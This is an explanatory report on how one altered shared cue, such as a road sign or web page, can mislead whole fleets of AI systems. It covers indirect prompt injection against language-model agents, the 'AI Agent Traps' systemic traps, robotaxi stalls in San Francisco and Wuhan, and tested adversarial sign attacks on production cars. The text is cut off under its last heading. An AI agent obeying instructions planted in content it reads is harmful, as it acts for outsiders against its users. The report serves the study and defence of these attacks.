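# Manipulating the shared environment that many deployed AI systems perceive at once

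## How one change in the world can reach many AI systems

Many AI systems get their information from the same places. Self-driving cars read the road signs, lane markings and traffic lights that highway authorities provide for human drivers. AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks for a user, read web pages that people wrote for other people. Someone who alters a sign or page can change what every system that reads it perceives, without needing access to the systems themselves. Damage, a power cut or an honest mistake can have the same effect. For more than a decade, researchers have studied inputs that mislead a single model, but they know much less about what happens when thousands of systems receive the same misleading input within a short time.

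A *shared cue* is a feature of the world, such as a sign, a signal or a web page, that many AI systems read and act on. For example, passing cars of the same make read a motorway speed-limit sign with the same type of camera and the same software. If something about the sign makes one car read 80 as 50, the next car of that make will probably read 50 too. A web page that explains how to install a popular piece of software can also be a shared cue. Thousands of coding agents, which write and run programs for their users, may open it in a week. If the page names the wrong package, the agents that trust it will install that package on computers whose owners never saw the page.

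A *fleet* is many copies of the same AI system in use at once, such as cars of one make or agents that run on one model. The problem can also reach beyond a single fleet, because products with different names and owners may react to a cue in the same way when many users depend on one AI model or on a few that behave alike (a *model monoculture*).

### Four conditions for a fleet-wide failure

A misleading sign does not by itself bring down a fleet. Four conditions have to hold together:

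1. Many systems meet the cue. A sign on a farm track reaches few cars, however badly they misread it.
2. They read it the same way. If half the cars misread the sign and the others do not, the failure is partial. If each car errs in its own direction, the errors may partly cancel.
3. The response does harm. A car that misreads a limit but checks it against a stored map may do nothing unusual at all.
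4. Correction is slow, compared with the rate at which systems arrive.

The fourth condition is easy to underrate. Suppose 50 cars of one make pass an altered sign every hour. If the road authority restores the sign after two hours, 100 cars will have passed it; after three days, 3,600 will have. A web page can reach readers far faster than a sign. Its owner can usually repair it in minutes, so most of the delay is the time it takes to notice that something is wrong. Correction also includes getting the affected systems working again. Even if a fleet stops safely, people must restart any cars that cannot restart themselves.

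Engineers who study nuclear plants use a similar idea, the common-cause failure. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, records one when two or more components fail within a limited period, the failures result from a single shared cause and a "coupling mechanism", and they occur within the component's established boundary. The coupling mechanism is whatever lets one cause reach several components, such as a common design or maintenance routine. For a fleet of cars, the altered sign is the cause and the identical software is the coupling. The regulator also counts deficiencies that would have made the components fail if they had been needed. Counting such deficiencies would be useful for fleets too, because a common blind spot is a problem even before anyone finds the sign that triggers it. The parallel is weaker in one respect, because a fleet, unlike a pump, can have an opponent who looks for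 the change to a shared cue that will affect the most systems.

An attack on a single AI system looks similar from outside to the manipulation of a shared cue. But when someone breaks into one car or manipulates one chatbot session, the damage is limited to that car or session unless the attacker repeats the work. Altering a shared cue takes the same amount of work whether ten systems read it or ten thousand.

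A faulty software update can disable a whole fleet at once, which makes it similar in scale to a shared-cue failure. But the fault in an update is in the maker's own code, and the maker knows which machines received it and can withdraw it. When a sign or web page is at fault, the software hasn't changed, so the maker will find no change in its records, and the thing that needs repair usually belongs to someone else. One cue can also mislead products from several makers, whereas an update affects only the machines that install it.

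Poisoned training data affects an AI system during training, whereas a shared cue affects it during use. An attacker places false or manipulative material where a developer will collect it, and training on that material changes the model. Removing the source afterwards does not undo the change. In the simple case, a shared cue stops affecting newly arriving systems once someone restores the original. The same web page can act in both ways if agents read it today and a developer collects it for training next year.

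### Indirect prompt injection, and why models lack a boundary

A web page can give an AI agent false facts, as a road sign can a car, but it can also give the agent instructions. *Indirect prompt injection* means instructions placed in content that an AI system reads while doing a task for someone else. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept. Most earlier work on hostile prompts had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an application that fetches web pages or files lets outsiders write part of the model's input, and they demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on test applications they built on GPT-4. The chat sidebar in the Edge browser could read the user's open page, including text invisible to the user, and instructions on the page affected the model.

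Greshake and colleagues described several ways to deliver planted instructions, which differ in how many systems they can reach. An attacker can send the instructions to chosen victims, for instance by email, and so reach only as many systems as the attacker has addresses for. With what they call passive methods, the attacker puts the text in a public place, such as a website, a social media post or a code repository, and waits for systems to retrieve it. Only this second route creates a shared cue, which is why they wrote of effects on potentially millions of users. They also described agents that copy planted text into a lasting memory. Restoring the page then no longer ends the effect, and the attack differs from poisoning training data only in degree.

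A model can follow orders from strangers because it receives commands and data through the same channel, a fault that computing has met many times. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) traces it back to telephone networks that carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could command the switch. The standard fix from the 1980s on was to send commands on a separate channel. Database software had the same fault in SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent this by passing the text to the database in a form that it will never treat as a command.

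A language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes which token is likely to come next. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of a fetched web page all go into that sequence, and the same layers of the network process all of it, as *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) describes. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns security staff not to expect prompt injection to be solved the way SQL injection was. Database engines treat instructions and data differently by design, and programmers only had to use that separation properly. Language models have no built-in separation, so developers have to add one by marking outside text as data or by training the model to give such text less authority. *A Lifecycle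 and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise concludes that delimiters, role labels and written warnings are good practice but do not create a hard boundary.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that prompt injection cannot be perfectly prevented in models that represent instructions and data in the same way and have no enforced separation between them. Because all text has the same kind of internal representation, the model cannot reliably recover who wrote which part. Attention, the mechanism through which tokens influence one another, then carries untrusted text into the computation that determines what the model does. Training cannot fully correct this, because it covers a finite number of phrasings and the same instruction can be phrased in infinitely many ways. The theorem does not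 rule out perfect prevention in a different architecture, and it does not estimate how often attacks succeed against the present one. A model may resist nearly every attempt, but its developer cannot guarantee that it will resist them all.

Two qualifications matter for any statistics on the subject. First, counting planted instructions on pages does not measure how often agents obey them, a distinction that *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* insists on. Second, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that even a perfect separation of instructions from data would leave agents exposed to false data. An agent that follows no outside orders can still be misled, like the car at the altered speed-limit sign, and copy a wrong account number from a page into a payment.

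### The arithmetic of correlated failure

*Correlated failures* are failures that occur together more often than they would if each system failed independently. If a fleet has N systems and each fails with probability p on a given occasion, the expected number of failures is Np, whether or not the failures are correlated. Correlation widens the spread around that average.

Write ρ for the *error correlation* between two systems: 0 if their errors are independent, 1 if they always fail on the same occasions. Each system on its own contributes p(1 − p) to the variance of the total. Each ordered pair of different systems adds ρp(1 − p), and there are N(N − 1) such pairs. Adding these up gives

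variance of the number of failures = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

Statisticians use the formula when units in the same group resemble each other. For example, *Prediction Intervals for Overdispersed Binomial Endpoints* applies it to control groups in toxicology. In a large fleet, (N − 1)ρ can be large even when ρ is small.

Take 1,000 cars, each with a 1% chance of failing on a given day. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, says how far a typical day strays from the average:

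| Error correlation ρ | Average failures per day | Standard deviation | Effective number of independent cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | about 3 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 10 | about 10 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 10 | about 32 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 10 | about 99 | 1 |

At ρ = 0, between 4 and 16 cars fail nearly every day, and the operator can plan for that. At ρ = 1, no car fails on 99 days out of 100, and all 1,000 fail on the remaining day.

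The middle of the table is harder to picture because ρ alone does not determine the shape of the distribution. In one common model, the beta-binomial, the failure probability varies from day to day but is the same for all cars on any one day. With ρ = 0.1, this model gives no failures on about 65% of days and more than 100 on about one day in 40. If the cars failed independently, a day with no failures would occur about once in 23,000 days, and a day with more than 100 would in practice never occur. The correlated fleet therefore looks better than the independent one on most days, so an operator who judges it by a few quiet weeks will overestimate its safety.

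Although the average is 10 in every row, correlation affects expected harm when failures compete for the same remedy or make each other worse. If each failure did the same damage regardless of the others, total expected harm would not depend on ρ. A team that can recover 20 stopped cars a day can handle almost every day at ρ = 0 but is overwhelmed on the worst day at ρ = 1. Stopped cars also block roads, so a hundred of them in one district do more than a hundred times the harm of one.

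The last column of the table translates correlation into a head count. The *effective number of independent systems* is the size of a truly independent group whose average failure rate would vary as much as that of the real group:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

As N grows, this number approaches a limit of 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.1, a thousand cars count for 9.9 independent ones, and a million cars count for 10. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), on AI agents in financial markets, derives the same limit by splitting the variance of the group's average into a part that shrinks as the group grows and a constant part equal to ρ times the variance of a single agent. Spreading users over several suppliers helps only to the extent that the suppliers' models make different errors. In a model of AI financial advice, *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) finds a maximum of 2.0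 independent investors for the current mix of providers, and only 3.5 for a perfectly even spread over many.

Measured correlations between AI models can be large enough to matter. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that a panel of ten AI judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges would. They caution that this figure summarises lost information and does not mean that three or four judges could replace the ten.

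Hossain and colleagues also show that an average correlation can hide the pattern of failures that causes the damage. In the car example, suppose that 200 of the 1,000 cars are of one make and always fail together, while the other 800 fail independently. The average correlation over all pairs is only about 0.04, yet all 200 cars of that make fail on one day in 100.

The formula is even less reliable for deliberate attacks, because p and ρ are averages over the situations a fleet ordinarily meets, and an attacker does not choose situations at random. The effect of an altered sign depends on the share of the fleet that misreads that particular sign, which may be close to 100% even if the fleet's everyday errors are rare and scattered. A low ρ on ordinary inputs is therefore only weak evidence about sabotage, though it is decent evidence about accidents.

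### "AI Agent Traps" and its systemic category

In March 2026, Franklin, Tomašev and three colleagues at Google DeepMind posted *AI Agent Traps* on the preprint server SSRN. They use the term "trap" for web content built to misdirect or exploit a visiting agent. The attacker alters the environment rather than the model. The paper compares protecting agents with making self-driving cars recognise tampered road signs.

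The paper sorts traps by the part of the agent's working cycle that they target. Four of its six categories cover a single agent's perception, reasoning, memory and actions, and a fifth covers the human who supervises the agent. The sixth, "systemic traps", covers inputs that cause large-scale failure because many agents respond to them in a correlated way. Franklin and colleagues attribute much of this weakness to the similarity of current models. Agents with similar training data, objectives or underlying models are likely to react alike, and an action that is harmless when one agent takes it can be ruinous when they all take it at once.

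They list five sorts of systemic trap, two of which closely fit the case of a shared cue. In a congestion trap, a signal shows that something scarce is available, such as an empty road or a cheap stock, and similar agents all rush for it. In an interdependence cascade, one false item, such as a fabricated financial report, moves some agents, whose reactions become signals for others, so the attacker does not need every agent to read the original item. A third sort, tacit collusion, also relies on a common signal, which pricing agents could use to keep prices high without exchanging messages. The last two use other mechanisms. One splits a harmful payload into innocent-looking pieces that cooperating agents reassemble, and the other invents many fake agents to sway a group.

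*AI Agent Traps* presents a framework and reports no measurements of its own. It supports the systemic category with game theory, simulations and older events, mainly the 2010 "Flash Crash", in which a large automated sell order set off a spiral among trading algorithms. The crash shows that automated systems reacting to the same prices can fail together within seconds, but those algorithms were not language-model agents and were not misled by a planted false page.

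Franklin and colleagues call systemic traps a "more theoretical attack surface", one they expect to emerge as agents become numerous, and they note that many of their categories have no standard benchmark. Franklin sounded more certain on X, where he wrote that the attacks are not theoretical and that every type has a documented proof of concept, according to The Decoder's article *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"*. The two statements are compatible if "proof of concept" means a demonstration of the mechanism in a laboratory or a simulation, but not if it means that one planted page has been seen to disable a fleet of agents. The paper reports no such case and gives no estimate of how likely one is. Evidence on that has to come from incidents with real fleets and from tests of individual systems.

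## San Francisco, December 2025: traffic lights go dark and a robotaxi fleet stalls

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation of the electricity company PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. At one point 130,000 customers had no power, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Many traffic lights went dark, and driverless taxis from Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, stopped at intersections and in traffic lanes. There was no attacker, and the dark signals gave no false information. Human drivers had to cope with them too. The case shows how a fleet responds when a shared cue changes in many places at once, but it does not show that anyone can cause such a change at will.

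### The course of the day

Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, one of two state agencies that regulate robotaxis, that the first traffic signals went dark at noon. Between then and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. The company says they had no notable trouble for the first few hours. But firefighters who reached the substation at 2:20 p.m. found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it so that more units could get in, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also wrote on behalf of the city's fire, police and emergency departments. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began calling some cars back to the depot, but only because the power had failed at its own buildings.

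The trouble became widespread at around 5 p.m. An ambulance that set out at 5:14 arrived 40 minutes late after a stalled Waymo car held it up. Firefighters set out at 5:32 for a fire near Grant Avenue, but a Waymo car blocking the whole avenue stopped one of their units. A dispatcher called Waymo's hotline for emergency workers at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later. Meanwhile, Mayor Daniel Lurie was texting Waymo's chief executive about the blocked fire truck, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55.

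Suspending the service stopped new trips but did not clear the streets. The city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m. From 2 p.m. to midnight, it counted 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Waymo cars blocked public transport in seven of them, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. SFMTA considers these figures too low because its staff had more urgent work than filing reports. Waymo resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

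Waymo also disclosed 1,593 "stoppage events", which the state defines as stops of two minutes or more in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96% of them ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases, according to the county transportation authority, SFCTA. SFCTA also reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this must be the number of stops, since Waymo had only 829 cars in the area. Not every stop happened at a dark signal. Waymo points out that the total includes cars caught in ordinary congestion or behind other stationary vehicles. The company has not published how long the stops lasted, which is the information the city most needs for its emergency planning.

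### Why remote confirmation became a bottleneck

Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. A car can usually do this alone, but it sometimes sends a request to a remote assistant, a person in an operations centre, to confirm that it is safe to cross, and waits for the answer. Assistants respond with advice, which the software can use or reject. They do not steer the cars or, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), watch them continuously.

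Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reported three days later that the fleet had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But requests for confirmation spiked, a backlog formed, and some cars waited at intersections for confirmation. So the cars could handle dark signals in most cases, and the weak point was the check that Waymo had added for the rest. The company had introduced it out of caution in its early days, and it had worked well in smaller outages.

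Waymo has not said how many requests came in that evening or how many people were available to answer them. In February 2026 it had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. A hypothetical example shows why such a ratio can be ample on most days but far too low on an exceptional one.

Suppose 600 cars share 20 assistants, who can each answer one request a minute. On a normal day each car sends about one request an hour, because of something like a badly parked lorry or a builder waving traffic through, so the assistants receive an average of 10 requests a minute. Because the cars run into these problems independently, more than 20 requests arrive in the same minute only about once in ten hours, and the assistants soon catch up.

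Now the lights go out, and every moving car sends three requests an hour. The whole fleet would produce 30 a minute, and the assistants can still answer only 20. The queue grows until so many cars are standing in it that the ones still moving send no more than 20 a minute. If N is the number of cars, r the number of requests each moving car sends per minute and μ the number the assistants can answer per minute, then the number of waiting cars settles at about

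N − μ/r,

as long as this is above zero. Here it is 600 − 20/0.05 = 200. A third of the fleet is standing still at any moment, and each request takes about ten minutes. At six requests an hour, 400 cars are waiting and the delay is 20 minutes. At two an hour the assistants would just about have kept up, so the system gives little warning before it fails.

Spare staff can absorb chance clusters of unrelated requests, but they do not protect against a cause that raises every car's request rate at once. Chance clusters matter less as a fleet grows, so growth can make a blackout worse by leading a company to keep fewer spare staff per car. With ten times as many cars, 130 assistants would cover the chance clusters about as well as 200, and a company watching its costs might well hire 130. In the same blackout, 57% of its cars would then be waiting instead of 33%. A worldwide pool of assistants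 does help if the trouble stays in one city, because cars elsewhere keep sending requests at their usual rate.

The example leaves out the traffic. A waiting car blocks the cars behind it, some of them from the same fleet, so delays cause further stops. A resident quoted by Fortune (2025) counted five Waymo cars crowding the intersection outside his apartment.

The emergency hotline was overloaded as well. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. SFCTA reports that at a hearing in March 2026, Waymo blamed the slow answers on the same surge of requests. The team that deals with emergency workers is part of Waymo's remote assistance operation, so the surge also affected the service the city needed to get the cars moved.

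### Other explanations

Waymo's account has decent support, though most of the evidence comes from Waymo itself. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on, which would be very unlikely if the cars had been unable to handle dark signals. The dispatchers' long waits also suggest that Waymo had too few people to answer them.

Some details are harder to explain. The surge began five hours after the first signals failed, and the filing does not explain the delay. More signals may have failed by then, or evening traffic may have made the crossings harder. The dispatchers' calls also began at about 3 p.m., when, by Waymo's account, the cars were still handling the outage. The blackout cannot fully explain the slow answers on the hotline either, because during an emergency in June 2025, dispatchers made five calls and spent 38 minutes on the line without an effective response.

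Before Waymo published its explanation, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith offered several others as speculation in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. One was that the power cut had taken down the wireless networks, so the cars could not reach anybody. A complete loss of contact does not fit Waymo's report that requests kept arriving and answers came late. Patchy coverage could still have slowed some answers, but neither Waymo nor the city reports patchy coverage. Smith also wondered whether the assistants had answered and the cars had rejected their advice. The software can reject advice, but no published account shows whether it did so during the outage.

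Smith's other two suggestions concern how companies organise the work. He had seen firms in the industry with poor systems for sorting and assigning requests once these exceed capacity, which can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Waymo told the March hearing that it had since created a kind of triage for operational problems, which is some indirect evidence that it had this weakness. Smith also suggested that a company may treat each car as a separate case. Pictures from that evening showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, and in such a jam somebody has to work out which car must move first. A quarter of the city's 42 incidents involved more than one driverless car, so such clusters were common, but the figure does not show how Waymo's assistants dealt with them. Both suggestions are compatible with a backlog and would help to explain why it lasted so long.

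Smith had also questioned whether stopping to wait for help is an acceptable fallback. He wrote that a car arguably belongs in level 3 of the industry's automation scale, not level 4, if it pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not. Level 4 is for cars that can reach a safe state without a human.

### What Waymo changed and what the authorities required

Waymo sent its whole fleet a software update that gives the cars information about power cuts in their area. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, and cars there send fewer requests for confirmation. A sudden rise in requests about dead signals also triggers an internal alert. The update addresses the right part of the problem because it lowers the request rate r for every car at once, whereas extra staff would only raise μ. But all the cars in a region now rely on one more shared input, and a wrong marking would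 affect them all.

The company told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's current rulemaking. SFMTA instead asked the state to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, exercises with city agencies to test those plans, and disclosure of where cars stop and for how long. The commission has not yet taken up these requests. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal dated 4 September, covers exemptions, permit reinstatement, operating areas, airports and purpose-built vehicles, and leaves the proceeding open.

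At the March hearing, held by a committee of the city's Board of Supervisors, Waymo apologised and agreed that emergency workers should not have to move its cars. Its representatives declined to say how long cars had blocked traffic, how many operating cars there were per remote staff member, or when the company would have more capacity.

The state's Department of Motor Vehicles went further. Its new rules, announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, require companies to respond to calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds and let local officials send electronic orders to clear an area. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. The legislature had passed a law on the subject, AB 1777,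 in 2024, so the provisions were not simply a reaction to the blackout. Companies must also report more about immobilised vehicles, as Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* notes. The 30-second limit would have mattered a good deal to the dispatcher on hold about Grant Avenue, but it doesn't cover requests from a company's own cars, where the backlog began.

Senator Ed Markey asked the federal road safety agency to investigate the industry's use of remote helpers, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

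### Other fleet stoppages in 2026

Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in San Francisco again on 4 July 2026, in traffic after a fireworks display. Some ran out of power and needed a tow, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Waymo blamed the congestion, and there is no sign that the cars all misjudged something in the same way, so the incident is a weak parallel to the December 2025 stall.

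A closer case occurred in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026, when robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of main roads. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Baidu had more than 1,000 robotaxis in the city. Estimates of the number that stopped range from 80 to somewhat over 100. Some cars behind them could not brake in time, and one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours, but the police reported no injuries. The police described the incident as a system failure. According to 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese article published 100 days later, the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimum risk" routine that makes a car stop where it is. That explanation is plausible, and a customer service worker told one passenger much the same that night. But FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026)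 reports that Baidu had still not published the specific cause by early September, when the service was back in only a few outer districts.

If the article is right, a link belonging to the company failed and nothing on the streets of Wuhan had changed, so the case resembles a faulty software update more than a changed shared cue. Still, the cars in both cities stopped and waited for outside help. China's draft national safety standard, completed in June 2026, addresses that dependence by requiring the car to find a reasonable course of action with its own systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails.

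## Altered road signs and lane markings tested on production cars

The stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan happened without an attacker. To cause a similar failure on purpose with a road sign, someone would need an alteration that many production cars misread in the same way. Researchers have fooled image-recognition models with altered signs since 2017, but mostly models they had trained or downloaded for the purpose. Tests on production cars are rare, and their results differ considerably from the laboratory figures.

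### The stop-sign experiments of 2018

In the best-known experiments, published in 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on a stop sign that caused an image classifier to label it a 45 mph speed-limit sign. An image classifier is a model that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of categories. This one was small, with about 739,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), according to Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*. The version they used distinguishes 16 types of US sign in pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. A car's system must also find the sign in a moving scene before it can classify it.

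Researchers kept using this classifier and a few others like it for years, and Pavlitska and colleagues found that the results depended largely on that choice. General-purpose image networks were much harder to fool, and two of the five they tried resisted both conspicuous and inconspicuous alterations. When they moved a camera towards printed signs, the 2018 classifier misread an inconspicuously altered stop sign every time, while the same network trained on German signs did so in fewer than 2% of cases. A successful attack on this classifier is therefore weak evidence about other models, and even weaker evidence about cars.

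News reports often skipped that step. CBS News, for example, wrote in 2020 that the stickers had fooled "a self-driving car", although the 2018 experiments included no commercial car.

A test on real cars prompted that report. The security company McAfee had tried altered speed-limit signs on two 2016 Tesla models, which used an older Mobileye camera system. The camera read a 35 mph sign as 85, although many people who looked at the sign did not notice the change. One car began to accelerate towards 85 before the testers braked. That seemed to be possible only with the first version of a cruise control feature, and only if the driver switched it on in a particular way. A 2020 car with Mobileye's newest camera did not misread the sign, though McAfee's testing of it was very limited. McAfee called the work "highly academic at this time".

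### Four cars and thirty combinations

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran the most informative test so far, reported in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* and presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2025. They listed six earlier studies that had fooled sign-recognition models with printed patches or posters. Only two of those studies had tested a commercial car, and each had tested just one car model.

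Wang and colleagues tested four borrowed or rented cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the US. By agreement with the manufacturers, they list five models that include the four they tested, without saying which one they left out: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. They call the tested cars C1 to C4. C1 recognises only stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise only speed limits, and C2 recognises both, which makes five functions to test.

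Wang and colleagues concentrated on hiding attacks, which alter a real sign so that a system no longer detects it. Manufacturers keep their recognition models secret, so an attacker has to develop the alteration on another model and hope that it *transfers*, meaning that it also works on the car. Wang and colleagues reproduced three published attacks, consulting the original researchers, and prepared each one on two publicly available models. With five functions to test, this gave 30 combinations.

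The team ran the tests on the empty roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, driving each car past each sign three times at 5 mph, the speed limit there. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. For a stop sign, that means before the car reaches it. The cars display a new speed limit only as they pass the sign, because the limit does not apply until then. All the cars recognised the unaltered signs in every run.

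The alteration worked in all three runs for two of the 30 combinations and in none for the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models in the original papers. Both successes were against C2's stop-sign function. The same car read all the altered speed-limit signs correctly.

One of the two successes used the method from 2018. The old headlines about real cars were premature, but by 2024 they were partly true of at least one production car. Success on research models was a poor guide even to which attack would do best on the road. The 2018 method had a published transfer rate of only 18.9%, while the attack with the highest published rate, 89.8%, did not work on any of the four cars.

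The 6.67% figure is the share of combinations that worked, not the chance that a car will miss an altered sign. Each combination worked either every time or never. For C2, two of the six altered stop signs disappeared from the display every time. For the other four functions, none of the 24 combinations had any effect.

With only three runs per combination, an attack that worked every time could have a true success rate as low as 37%, at the 95% confidence level, and one that failed every time could have a rate as high as 63%. Wang and colleagues reply that the light would have changed during a longer test, and that every approach already gives the camera many chances to detect the sign. The second point is a good reason to trust the two successes, since the system must have missed the sign throughout three whole approaches. It is less convincing for the failures, because a car that displayed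 the sign may have recognised it only briefly, and the attack could still have hidden it for most of the approach.

### Spatial memorization

To find out why the attacks did so much worse on cars than on research models, Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove the car past the sign's former location. C2, C3 and C4 responded in every run as if the sign were still there. The researchers call this *spatial memorization*, meaning that the system stores a detected sign and its location until the car has passed that spot, however long that takes. Ordinary object tracking, which links detections from one video frame to the next, typically drops an object within three seconds of last detecting it.

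Storing detected signs makes it harder to hide a real sign and easier to pass off a false one. A single detection is enough to put a sign on the display, so a hiding attack has to work at every moment when the system could store the sign. An *appearing attack*, the researchers' term for presenting a false sign, needs to succeed only once.

The usual score for an attack averages its success rate over all the camera frames, which obscures this difference. Suppose an attack never works in the first half of the approach and always works in the second, for an average of 50%. If the attack is meant to hide a sign, its true success rate is zero, because the car has already stored the sign in the first half. If it is meant to create a sign, the true rate is 100%, because the car will store the false sign in the second half.

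Wang and colleagues therefore propose two new measures. Let *d* be the distance from which the system can normally detect the sign, *v* the speed of the car and *t* the shortest time in which the system can detect and store a sign. The approach then contains *m* = *d*/(*vt*) moments at which it could do so. Divide the distance into *n* equal stretches, and let *f*ᵢ be the share of frames in stretch *i* in which the attack works. The success rates for the whole approach are

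hiding (SysHA) = ∏ *f*ᵢ^(*m*/*n*)

appearing (SysAA) = 1 − ∏ (1 − *f*ᵢ)^(*m*/*n*),

where ∏ means that the terms for all the stretches are multiplied together. If the attack works equally well at every distance, these reduce to *f*^*m* and 1 − (1 − *f*)^*m*. For an approach with five such moments, the results are:

| Success rate at each moment | Hiding a real sign | Getting a false sign accepted |
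|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 67% |
| 50% | 3% | 97% |
| 80% | 33% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 77% | almost 100% |

A false sign that works 20% of the time at each moment is thus more likely to succeed over the whole approach than a hiding attack that works 80% of the time. If both attacks have the same success rate *f* at each of *m* moments, hiding can never do better, because *f*^*m* is at most *f* and 1 − (1 − *f*)^*m* is at least *f*.

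The new measures change how successful the published attacks appear. When Wang and colleagues ran the three hiding attacks against the models they were designed for, the average success rates were 57%, 87% and 48% by the old measure but 7%, 45% and 5% by the new one. On six other research models, the mean for the three attacks dropped from 39% to 13%. One of the original papers had also proposed an appearing attack, which looked weaker than its hiding attack by the old measure. By the new one, the appearing attack was about five times as successful as the hiding attack on models it wasn't designed for, at 64% against 12%.

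However, the formulas treat the moments as independent. On the real cars the results were all or nothing, which suggests that a system that misses a sign at one moment will often miss it at the next. If the outcomes were perfectly correlated across moments, hiding a sign would succeed as often as the old average suggested. SysHA therefore probably understates how often hiding attacks succeed, and SysAA probably overstates how often false signs do, but nobody knows by how much.

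The low speed on the roof may also have made the cars look safer than they are. A system that can detect a sign from 50 metres away and needs one second to store it would have about 22 chances to do so at 5 mph, but fewer than four at 30 mph. By the formula, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each moment would succeed in about 9% of approaches at 5 mph and 68% at 30 mph. Wang and colleagues used speeds of 25 to 35 mph when they recalculated the published attacks, so those results are not directly comparable with the 6.67% for the cars.

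Spatial memorization also cannot be the whole explanation. C1 showed no evidence of memorization and still displayed the stop sign in all 18 attack runs, while C2 clearly had it and was the only car that missed any signs. Wang and colleagues describe memorization only as one potential major factor. They speculate that C2's stop-sign function was so vulnerable because its maker may have tuned it to avoid false alarms, or because it may use an older model, since new designs take years to reach production.

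### False signs on production cars

If making a car detect a false sign is easier than hiding a real one, false signs should work better on real cars, and the newest test on production cars supports this. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) printed images that a recognition system takes for a sign but most people do not, and drove cars from two leading brands past them ten times for each arrangement. In 97% of runs, the car displayed a sign that was not there, either a 5 km/h speed limit or a warning about children crossing. The images contained no commands for the car, unlike written signs that can mislead models that read text.

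The images did not have to look like signs to people, so Ma and colleagues also showed pictures to 121 participants. Only 21% thought the images contained a real sign, compared with 90% for genuine signs. A driver who sees an unexpected speed limit on the dashboard may therefore not know where it came from.

The cars in this test displayed the false signs, but Ma and colleagues do not report whether any slowed down. They studied the driving response in a simulator, using a stop sign, and the car stopped in all ten runs. On the road, they tested only two commercial systems and two types of sign. They give a single success rate for all the arrangements, so the result does not show how well any one image worked across both brands.

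They also tried several defences. Of three that look for suspicious patches, the most effective cut the attack's success rate to 44%, but the system then detected only 4% of genuine signs, which would be worse than the attack itself. With the least disruptive of the three, the system still detected 97% of genuine signs, but the attack worked 83% of the time. They tested these defences on a research model, and a manufacturer might do better.

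### How many cars one altered sign can affect

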